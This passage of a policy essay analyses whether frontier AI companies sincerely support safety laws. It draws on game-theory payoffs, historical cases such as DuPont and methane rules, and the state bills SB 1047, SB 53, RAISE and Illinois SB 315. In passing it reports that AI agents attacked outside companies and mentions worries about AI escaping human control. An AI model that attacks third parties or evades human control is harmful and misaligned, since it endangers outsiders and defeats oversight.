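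This threshold depends on what a company fears. A company that sees a Chinese lead as a calamity might value it at 0 instead of 1, and would stop supporting the law once *r* passed one third. A company that grows more worried about accidents might value the race at 1.5 instead of 2, and would support the law until *r* reached three quarters. Two executives who agree about how close China is can therefore disagree about the law in good faith.

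Amodei reasons similarly. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that his September essay argues democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If American labs were six months ahead, a law that delayed them by three months would leave *r* near zero, while a year's delay would push it close to one. In the second essay, Amodei still rejects a full stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

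Amodei also wants to change *r*. A bigger lead would allow a longer slowdown, and Anthropic credits American export controls on chips with preserving the democracies' advantage in computing power. The last of the three steps in his plan is to try to coordinate with China, which would bring the outside rival under the same limits. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so its support for the controls doesn't show whether it cares more about security or profit.

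Amodei had previously been much less willing to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read an earlier Amodei essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. By September 2026 China was still in the race, but Amodei gave two new reasons for worry: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. In the game, both reduce the value of racing. The change fits a company whose fears had grown, but by then Anthropic also had a lead to protect.

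Competition with China is a serious objection to a year-long pause, but a weak one to rules that take little time, such as a duty to report accidents, which would not delay any company enough to lose a lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause in September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. A company that cites China to oppose every rule is probably not giving its real reason. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri accuses companies of doing this because they prefer freedom to accountability. He cites a March 2025 submission in which OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," though sixteen months later Altman was discussing a slowdown with the White House.

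Abiri makes two other points against giving up safety rules to stay ahead. The first is that leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that scraps its rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. This is persuasive about rules that cause little delay, but it can support the opposite conclusion about a mandatory slowdown, because a country with a small lead can delay less before losing it. The second is that clear rules can help companies plan, while uncertainty about liability paralyzes them, a complaint similar to that of employers in 1910.

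Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but doubts that "a lead in AI" means much. Having the best model is not enough to build drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, since Amodei says the Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control and would be a military threat only if they kept control. But Bauschard is right that being overtaken on a benchmark for a few months need not be a disaster. If it isn't, the payoff of 1 is too low, and American companies could risk supporting a stricter law.

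### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence and opposed new limits for more than a decade, though it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

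One explanation for DuPont's support of CFC regulation is that it stood to profit, as James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs were cheap and many companies made them. Substitutes were more expensive and harder to develop, which favored companies with large laboratories. Customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs, so only a law could create the market. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look less likely.

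Accommodation also explains part of DuPont's change in 1986. The American government was considering limits on CFCs, and a purely national law would have left DuPont's foreign competitors free to keep selling them. An international agreement bound those competitors too, as in the race game. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them.

The final step is harder to explain by profit. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15, a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced the phase-out. The market for substitutes had changed little that month, and the new information was scientific. The timing suggests that the evidence influenced DuPont's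 decision, though it might not have been enough if CFCs had been the company's main product.

This is a good example of interest alignment on any of these accounts. The public gained because less CFC reached the atmosphere, and DuPont's competitors were still free to make substitutes, which several did. As with workmen's compensation, the company still argued about the terms. Some of its substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and it resisted attempts to phase those out early.

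AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the substitutes DuPont could sell. A company with better methods for testing and controlling its models would come closest, because a strict safety law would make those methods more valuable. But most companies could not do what DuPont did and give up the product being regulated. Advanced AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, for example.

### Companies that backed a price on carbon

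Climate policy is a harder test, because companies that support it often gain at their competitors' expense. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) found that a company may support a climate rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more.

For example, a gas-fired power plant emits roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a coal-fired plant about 1 ton. A charge of $20 a ton adds $8 per megawatt-hour to the gas plant's costs and $20 to the coal plant's. If coal plants set the market price, the price rises by $20, and the gas plant's owner makes an extra $12 on every megawatt-hour.

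The gas company is raising its rivals' costs, but this isn't necessarily capture. Coal plants pay more because they pollute more, and they can lower the charge by polluting less. The public benefits from less pollution whether coal companies close their plants or clean them up. By contrast, a fixed $20 million compliance cost burdens small AI developers more than large ones, however careful they are. A penalty that rises with the number of serious incidents would cost careless developers more, and a careful developer could support it both to gain an advantage and to make AI safer.

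The United States Climate Action Partnership, the largest American attempt at a climate alliance, combined several motives. Ten companies and four environmental groups launched it in January 2007. It asked Congress for a mandatory limit on emissions through cap and trade, a system in which the government issues a limited number of pollution permits that companies can buy and sell. General Electric, a founding member, made wind turbines and would have sold more of them under such a limit. Duke Energy burned a great deal of coal, so it would have faced large costs if it had to buy every permit.

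Duke's support looks more like accommodation. Democrats had just taken control of Congress, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that existing law covered greenhouse gases, so federal regulators might act without a new law. Companies that helped write the bill could also ask for free permits. The bill the House passed in June 2009 gave away most of the permits at first, with a large share going to local electric utilities.

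In February 2010, as the bill's prospects in the Senate faded, BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership. The Senate never voted on the bill. Their departure fits accommodation, since a company has less need to back a compromise when the threat of regulation recedes. But the oil companies also complained that the House bill treated them worse than coal-burning utilities, and a company that sincerely wanted a carbon price could have left for that reason. General Electric would still have had turbines to sell, and so a reason to support a carbon price, even if the threat of regulation had disappeared.

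### Pressure from investors

Some critics argue that frontier AI companies cannot sincerely want binding rules, whatever their founders believe. Building the most capable models takes so much money that only investors and large cloud companies can provide it, and they expect a return. On this view, a company that puts safety ahead of profit will lose its funding to one that does not, so the companies that remain at the frontier must maximize profit and will oppose laws that restrict them or reshape those laws in their favor.

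The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of its controlling nonprofit fired Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and nearly all the employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal authority to put its mission first, but Microsoft had the computing power and could hire the staff. Critics also point to lobbying. Axios reported that in September 2026 Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

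The objection about investor pressure applies mainly to alignment that depends on owners who value safety for its own sake. The employers who wanted workmen's compensation were trying to make money, and so are both developers in the race game. If a law makes a company more profitable, its investors should want the law too. Investors who own shares in both developers have an even stronger reason to want it. The two payoffs add up to 6 when both hold back, 5 when one races alone and 4 when both race, so someone who owns equal shares of each does best under the law. Investor pressure does, however, give companies a reason to seek the most profitable version of any law they support.

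Founders can sometimes resist their investors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Google's parent company, Alphabet. They can support a costly law without other shareholders' permission. But the same control would let them oppose a law that most of their shareholders wanted, so we can't infer a company's position from founder control alone.

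A company's legal form can also help. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its board. OpenAI is now also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Public benefit status protects directors who accept lower profits for safety, but it does little to make them do so, because generally only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose.

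Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, to stay true to its mission. If so, its investors tolerated some sacrifice while the company was growing fast and could expect to go public, which it did in November 2026. Before the sale, according to Karpf, Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Its new shareholders bought in knowing that figure, and they have not yet had to accept a law that would make the market much smaller.

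## Conditions for each kind of support, and evidence that separates them

Founders, investors and legal form all affect what an AI company wants. Its position on a particular bill also depends on what the bill would cost and what would happen if the bill failed. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, explains companies' strategies on environmental law by two similar factors, whether a company expects to gain or lose from a rule and how much pressure for regulation it sees. A company that expects to lose will fight the rule when the pressure is low and hedge when it is high, and this kind of hedging is accommodation. To tell the other explanations apart, we also need to know about rivals and workers.

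| Explanation | Conditions that favor it | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | A stricter law looks likely, and the company cannot easily move away from it | Endorse late, ask for the mildest version, and lose interest if the threat fades |
| Regulatory capture | The law costs rivals more, or regulators rely on the company's expertise | Back strict rules that spare its own products, or weak rules that block stricter ones |
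| Cross-class alliance | The company already pays for what the law requires, its competitors do not, and unions want the law | Campaign alongside unions, and oppose exemptions for cheaper competitors |
| Interest alignment | The law binds rivals alike, and it prevents losses larger than its cost or lets the company pass that cost on | Back the law early, without a threat, and defend strict rules that apply to itself |

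A company that can pass costs on to customers has less reason to fight any law. Aluminum producers can't, because the London Metal Exchange sets the price of their product every day. A company that can believably threaten to relocate has less need to compromise. Noranda Aluminum, for example, threatened to move to Mexico if the 2009 cap-and-trade bill became law.

State laws can also change what a company wants from Congress. *Home state effect*, which Meckling co-wrote, argues that companies' preferences on national policy shift once their home state has made them bear the cost of regulation. Such a company loses little if the same rule applies nationally, and its competitors in other states would have to bear the cost too.

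Several of these conditions often hold at once. For example, an AI developer might face a threat of stricter law, have weaker rivals and fear an accident. The conditions can suggest an explanation for the company's support, but we have to look at what the company does to choose between explanations.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

A company's statement is weak evidence of its preferences if it would lose nothing by saying the same thing whatever it wanted. A *costly signal* is an act that a company would be unlikely to take unless its stated preference were real. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain how governments can make threats believable when everyone knows they have reason to bluff. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes how people can show their resolve by making a sacrifice that an unresolved person would find too great.

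Suppose a safety law would be worth $20 million to one developer and would cost a second developer $20 million. Each would gain $5 million if legislators believed its support for the law was sincere. A press release costs nothing and changes no votes, so both developers issue one and legislators can't tell which is sincere. A serious campaign costs $3 million and raises the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, which is worth $4 million to the first developer and costs the second $4 million. Campaigning would therefore gain the first developer $6 million and lose the second $2 million, so only the first campaigns.

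The campaign separates the two developers because it can affect the vote. If it had no effect, both would spend the $3 million and come out $2 million ahead. A late endorsement of a law that is sure to pass is weak evidence of support for the same reason. The developer that dislikes the law can no longer stop it, so it loses nothing by praising it and may get a hearing from the regulators who will apply it.

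Even the campaign stops being informative if a good reputation is valuable enough. If that reputation were worth $8 million instead of $5 million, the second developer would gain a net $1 million by campaigning for a law it dislikes.

### Does support survive when the threat recedes?

Support that is only accommodation should fade when the threat does. American rules on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities are an unusually good test of this using Broockman's method. The Obama administration completed the rules in 2016, the Trump administration repealed them, and they returned under President Biden in 2021. In *Breaking ranks* (2025), Drahos followed the industry through all three administrations, using 71 confidential interviews and internal documents that a congressional inquiry had released.

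Under Obama, the trade associations and more than thirty companies opposed the federal methane rules or asked for weaker ones. Under Trump, while the government was dismantling the rules, twelve companies publicly supported federal regulation of methane, with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor among the first. A company that merely tolerated the rules could have kept quiet at that point. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest trade association, supported federal regulation only in 2021, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and could restore the rules with a simple majority. API's documents and public statements describe an effort to get "a seat at the table."

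The twelve companies' support is therefore much better evidence than API's. They also had plausible reasons for it. Finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and many large companies were already doing it. The twelve worried that careless producers were ruining the reputation of natural gas, which voluntary efforts by a few companies could not repair. Investors also pressed them. The signers of a 2015 letter on methane managed about $100 billion, and the signers of a similar 2019 statement managed more than $5.5 trillion.

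BP was among the companies that left the climate partnership in 2010 as the cap-and-trade bill lost support. Its record on methane was much better, so a company's support for one law is weak evidence that it will support the next.

This test is hard to apply because threats seldom disappear completely. One oil executive told Drahos that the company expected "more onerous regulations" if the industry's record on methane did not improve. A company that plans decades ahead may be accommodating a law that nobody has proposed yet. A sincere company may also stop publicly supporting a bill that has no chance of passing, because campaigning for it would waste money.

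### Is support the same in private as in public?

A company may support regulation in private but not in public, as well as the reverse. Under Obama, a few oil and gas companies favored federal methane rules in private and said nothing in public. "We weren't going to take on API," an executive at one of them recalled, referring to the American Petroleum Institute. Companies that publicly disagreed with the rest of the industry risked losing influence within it on other issues. Drahos calls this *strategic opposition*. An industry that appears united against a rule may therefore include some companies that privately support it.

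Tobacco companies also planned for regulation while they fought it. In 1999, when they were in court to stop the FDA from regulating cigarettes, an internal Philip Morris presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. This is weak evidence that Philip Morris wanted to be regulated, since a company that opposes regulation will still prepare for it if it expects to lose.

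This test should also cover a company's allies. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to fight a Massachusetts rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients. The company polled the public to learn which industries would be its most useful allies. Comparing only Philip Morris's own public and private statements would have missed much of its campaign.

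Private statements can also be tactical. The letter to Byrnes about Medicare was private but still part of a negotiation. Discussions that a company expects no outsider to read are better evidence, but they seldom become public until a lawsuit or an inquiry, often years after the vote. Interviews are quicker to obtain but less reliable. A former Environmental Protection Agency official told Drahos that companies' private positions on methane generally matched their public ones, while an oil executive said this was not true of every company.

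### Does the company defend the enforcement clauses?

The 2009 tobacco law shows how much can depend on clauses that few people read. Before setting a standard for cigarettes, the FDA had to consider whether the standard was technically achievable and whether it might create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected these conditions to produce years of lawsuits. Fees from tobacco companies would pay for the regulation, but the law didn't adjust the fees for inflation after 2019. It also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the committee that advises the FDA on tobacco science.

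If a cigarette company had fought to remove those conditions, that would have been good evidence that it wanted an effective regulator. Instead, the head of Philip Morris's parent company wrote a letter that endorsed the bill but repeated free-speech objections to some of the bill's limits on what manufacturers could tell consumers.

In an AI law, the clauses to watch would be those on who inspects the developer, what happens when the inspector misses a deadline, and how large the fines are. A $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. If that company supports mandatory testing but asks Congress to cap the fine at $1 million, it is asking for something close to a voluntary commitment.

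But a company can object to an enforcement clause in good faith. The employers who wanted workmen's compensation still fought over benefit levels, and some clauses are badly drafted. One sign of good faith is that the company offers a replacement that would be about as hard to evade. A company may also defend harsh penalties because it expects them to fall on others.

### Does the company pay or give up anything?

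CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal in a 2023 brief and applied them to AI. A company *ties its hands* when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test its models. *Sunk costs* are upfront costs it cannot recover, such as the price of building a large testing facility. *Installment costs* recur in the future, as when a developer agrees to let outsiders verify its work every year. *Reducible costs* are upfront costs that may shrink over time, and CSET's examples include research on making AI models easier to interpret.

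Reducible costs are probably the weakest evidence of the four, because a company might do the same research to improve its products. Installment costs seem stronger, since the company has to keep bearing them after the publicity has passed. A promise ties a company's hands only if someone will notice a breach and can penalize the company for it.

Any sacrifice a company makes to show support for a law should also be related to that law. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good behavior. A $20 million gift to a university shows that a developer has money to give, but it has little to do with regulation. If the developer publishes its test failures while Congress is considering a testing bill, the sacrifice is directly related to the bill, because opponents of its products can use those failures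 against it.

Some of the oil companies that supported methane rules lost goodwill. An executive at one said that other companies had treated it badly, adding, "I think it did hurt us." Shell's opposition to repealing the rules caused "heartburn" with the Trump administration, according to an internal company email. Environmental groups and investors praised the supporters, but another executive doubted that the praise had "moved a lot of capital," which makes it less likely that the companies supported the rules only to win approval.

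Outsiders usually have to guess at these costs and benefits. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and a sum that a legislator sees as a sacrifice may be a small part of a company's marketing budget.

### Does the company back rules that bind it more than its rivals?

Alcoa, an aluminum company, was among the most vocal supporters of the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. It has long-term contracts that supply nearly 70 percent of its smelting operations with hydroelectric power. Noranda had a single smelter, in Missouri, and bought its electricity from a utility that burned almost only coal. The bill would have raised Noranda's costs far more than Alcoa's, so we cannot tell from Alcoa's support whether it would have backed a rule that raised its own costs more than Noranda's.

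Kennard found that companies were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill if they could expect it to impose high costs on their competitors. But lobbying for a bill may itself be a tactic. In *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, Grumbach (2015) complains that the debate over American climate policy had neglected companies' preferences and the tactics to expect from them.

In a more recent example, the European Union is introducing a charge on the carbon in certain imports, which is supposed to replace the free pollution permits that its own industries receive. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025), those industries are pressing to keep the free permits as well. They would then avoid paying for most of their own carbon while their foreign competitors paid for theirs. Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group that wants the free permits to end, but a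 company that supports a charge on others and an exemption for itself clearly does badly on this test.

Passing the test is strong evidence of sincerity, but failing it reveals little, because few companies will volunteer for a rule that hurts them most, even if they want regulation. Companies may also misjudge where the costs will fall. Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the standard was harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, and it joined the campaign for a stricter one in 2007.

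### A worked example

To combine evidence like this using Bayes' rule, we start with the odds of one explanation against another and multiply them by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. The numbers here are illustrative.

A legislator thinks it equally likely that a company wants a safety law (alignment) and that it only tolerates the law (accommodation). A week before a vote that everyone expects to succeed, the company endorses the law. A company that wanted the law would do this 95 percent of the time, and one that only tolerated it would do so 90 percent of the time. The endorsement therefore raises the probability of alignment from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

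The legislator then learns that the company privately resisted an amendment that would have weakened the law. Suppose 60 percent of companies that wanted the law would do this, but only 10 percent of those that tolerated it. The odds of alignment are now six times higher, which makes its probability about 86 percent. If the company had not resisted the amendment, the probability would have fallen to about 32 percent.

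These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A skeptic who initially gives alignment a 10 percent chance ends at 41 percent after the same two pieces of evidence. An accommodating company that expected its private resistance to leak might resist the amendment 40 percent of the time, and a legislator who started at even odds would then end at 61 percent. Additional press releases don't justify multiplying the odds again, because a company that issues one will readily issue more.

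The example also leaves out capture. A company that wanted the law because it would ruin smaller rivals would resist the amendment too. Suppose the legislator initially considers alignment, accommodation and capture equally likely, and assumes that 60 percent of companies seeking capture would resist. Given only that the company resisted the amendment, the probabilities are 46 percent each for alignment and capture, and 8 percent for accommodation. The legislator can be fairly sure that the company wants the law, but still has to find out whether it would accept a version that gave it no advantage.

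### Sincerity and good policy

A sincere company can support a bad law. Suppose a developer's founders believe that open models are the greatest danger in AI, and they campaign for a ban on publishing weights even though it hurts their own interests. They would do well on most of these tests. If they are wrong about the danger, the ban would take useful models away from researchers and start-ups while preventing very little harm.

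A company can support a good regulation for selfish reasons. Xcel changed sides to gain market share, but the standard it campaigned for still required more renewable energy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a related argument by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's preferences is not proof of regulatory capture.

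A company's opposition doesn't necessarily prevent regulation either. Congress banned smoking on short flights in 1988 despite the tobacco industry's vehement objections. Glantz and his co-authors call smoke-free flights the one unequivocal public health success against tobacco in Congress.

Legislators still have a practical reason to care whether a company's support is sincere, because most laws leave the details to regulators. A company that only tolerated a law will probably try to weaken it while regulators work out those details, so Congress should write the important requirements into the statute. If the company wants the law to work, regulators can rely more on its expertise, though they should still check its advice on any rule that would hurt its competitors.

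## The record on state and European safety laws

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier AI by early December 2026, so most evidence of how the companies treat binding rules comes from three states and the European Union. Several companies changed their positions as these laws developed, so one can ask, as Broockman did about Medicare, whether their incentives had changed too.

### California's SB 1047

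State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited this limit when it called the requirements "not onerous." Developers would have had to write safety plans, assess the risk of catastrophe and keep the ability to shut their models down. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general read safety plans in full. The first version would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general sue a developer before any harm had occurred.

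Most of the large developers objected to SB 1047. Google registered as "oppose unless amended," and Meta registered "concerns." OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should handle AI regulation, The Verge reported. In all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, endorsed the bill. OpenAI has since endorsed state laws much weaker than SB 1047, so it probably objected mainly to the bill's contents and not to states making the rules.

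Anthropic's official position was "support if amended." It wanted the state to punish developers mainly after their models had caused harm, and it wanted the new regulator removed. Bustamante recounts in a European legal newsletter that Wiener dropped the regulator and the penalty of perjury on August 15 after advice from industry. Wiener also limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The following week, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. Anthropic praised the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, because nothing then prevented them from misleading the public about their tests.

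Amodei said in December 2026 that Anthropic had sought a compromise because Newsom would otherwise have vetoed the bill. Critics who work on AI safety say that the company lobbied hard to weaken it. Both accounts could be true, since the changes most likely to win over a governor were also changes that Anthropic wanted. But Anthropic still had objections after the August amendments. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists several, including short deadlines for reporting incidents, identity checks on cloud customers and whistleblower protections that Anthropic thought people could abuse. Anthropic raised these in a letter to the governor while he was deciding whether to sign the bill, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about getting the bill signed.

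Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, arguing that a bill limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe this, reasoning that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. The veto doesn't refute Amodei's account, since compromises sometimes fail.

Anthropic's behavior up to August fits accommodation. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so a strict law looked possible, and the company bargained for a milder one. Its August letter is weak evidence that it went beyond accommodation. By then a veto was a real possibility, and if Anthropic had disliked even the amended bill, it could have helped bring about a veto by joining its competitors in opposition. Instead it told the governor that the bill was probably better than no law. If Anthropic meant this,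 it preferred the bill to no law, though not strongly.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill on their report. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to be able to shut down their models. These duties apply only to developers that exceed thresholds for both computing power and revenue. San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

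The bill lost much of its force in its last weeks. A summer draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the same Assembly committee, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. The legislature removed protections for contractors who report dangers, as well as outside audits, which had been one of the experts' main recommendations. The July draft required a developer to report the theft of its model's weights if this could create a safety risk, but from September 5 the bill required a report only if the theft led to injury or death.

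Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after those amendments and four days before the Assembly vote. It was the only major developer to publicly endorse the bill before it passed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that Amodei said the bill required disclosures about testing that Anthropic "actually already does." This matches the tactic that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company asks lawmakers to require what it already does. It also fits interest alignment, because a developer that already publishes its test results has a reason to want competitors to do the same.

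Regulatory capture is a poor explanation if the supposed victims are start-ups, because the revenue threshold exempts them from the main duties. It is more plausible if the victims are other large labs that published less than Anthropic, though catching up would cost Google or Meta little.

As an alternative, OpenAI (2025) asked California, in an August letter to Newsom, to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both. California would have been relying on agreements it had not written and could not enforce. OpenAI also asked the state to spare small developers, arguing that large firms can absorb the costs of compliance and "early-stage teams often cannot." This request is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals, but a company that wants no state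 law has an obvious reason to side with the firms that would find it most expensive to follow.

Google took no public position. Meta was setting up a super PAC to resist state regulation, and it called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. The timing makes this praise nearly worthless as evidence of support, as it does the Chamber of Commerce's sympathetic remarks about elderly patients in 1965.

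Knowing who asked for each amendment to SB 53 would be the most useful evidence about the bill. If Anthropic fought to keep the audits, that would be strong evidence that it wanted an effective law. If it asked Wiener to remove them, its endorsement would look much more like accommodation. Anthropic gave Wiener technical help and spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, and Wiener also held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Nobody has taken credit for the changes. San Francisco Public Press (2026) later reported that Wiener's staff said they could not explain them and that legislative officials refused to release the correspondence.

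### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stricter than SB 53 on nearly every point. It prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm and required developers to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. It applied to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, regardless of their revenue.

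Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticized it, although the company went on to endorse SB 53 that September. Clark's criticism suggests that Anthropic supported a transparency law but not a stricter one.

In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, complaining in a memo that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." A week earlier, Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) had reported that the changes she wanted closely followed California's law and removed key provisions that the industry opposed. Andrew Gounardes, the act's state Senate sponsor, said that Hochul's office had insisted on the California approach and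 that "we could not get them to see our point of view."

| | SB 53, summer draft | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or cost threshold for the main duties | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
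| Theft of a model's weights | Report if it creates a safety risk | Report if it causes injury or death | Report if it increases the risk of serious harm | Report if it causes injury or death |

The change in threshold matters most for companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. A company that spent $1 billion on training but had no revenue would have fallen under the original RAISE Act. The final version exempts it from the main duties, although its models could be as dangerous as any other company's.

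San Francisco Public Press slightly overstated the similarity between the two laws when it described them as nearly indistinguishable in their effect. It found that about 95 percent of the text New York took over matched California's, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the final act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, which California's law does not match. A strict department could use that authority to recover some of what the legislature gave up. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the transparency requirements survived largely intact. But the final act dropped the ban on unsafe releases, the only provision that could have stopped a company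 from doing what it wanted.

The New York case shows how a weak law in one state can hold back a stronger one in another. California had already required the largest developers to write safety plans, so a matching law in New York would require little more of them. California's law also gave Hochul an easy compromise, because by adopting its text she could claim to have regulated AI without choosing between the bill's sponsors and its opponents. The result resembles capture by weak rules, as with the cigarette labels of 1965, although California's law did not stop New York from going further.

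### Illinois and the copying of one standard

OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 on opposite sides in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but the bill had no means of enforcing the plan. The law professor Gabriel Weil called this approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

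Anthropic opposed the liability shield even though it would have protected Anthropic too. This is better evidence of its preferences than its endorsement of SB 53, because it was turning down something of value. It may have given up little, though, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which required public safety plans and made developers liable if their models caused a child serious harm. The child-harm provision would have exposed OpenAI to more liability than Anthropic, because OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT and Anthropic restricts Claude to adults.

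OpenAI changed course after its employees complained. Chris Lehane said the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is difficult to accept because the shield was the main thing the bill offered developers, and a spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April as a way to reduce serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses.

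By May both companies were testifying for a third bill, SB 315, which followed the California and New York laws but added an annual outside audit for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported that the bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Several trade groups opposed the audits, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, said that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Few such companies have $500 million in revenue, but Kudon also argued, more persuasively, that the threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows.

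The audit clause was a real concession by the companies that supported it, since New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. If the plan says only that the company "may" consult outside experts, there is nothing to audit. The developer therefore decides how demanding its audit will be.

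The penalties are modest as well. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. A company would save $1 million by skipping the first audit and paying the fine, but lose $1 million by skipping the second. The large labs would probably comply anyway, because the embarrassment of a violation may matter more to them than the fine.

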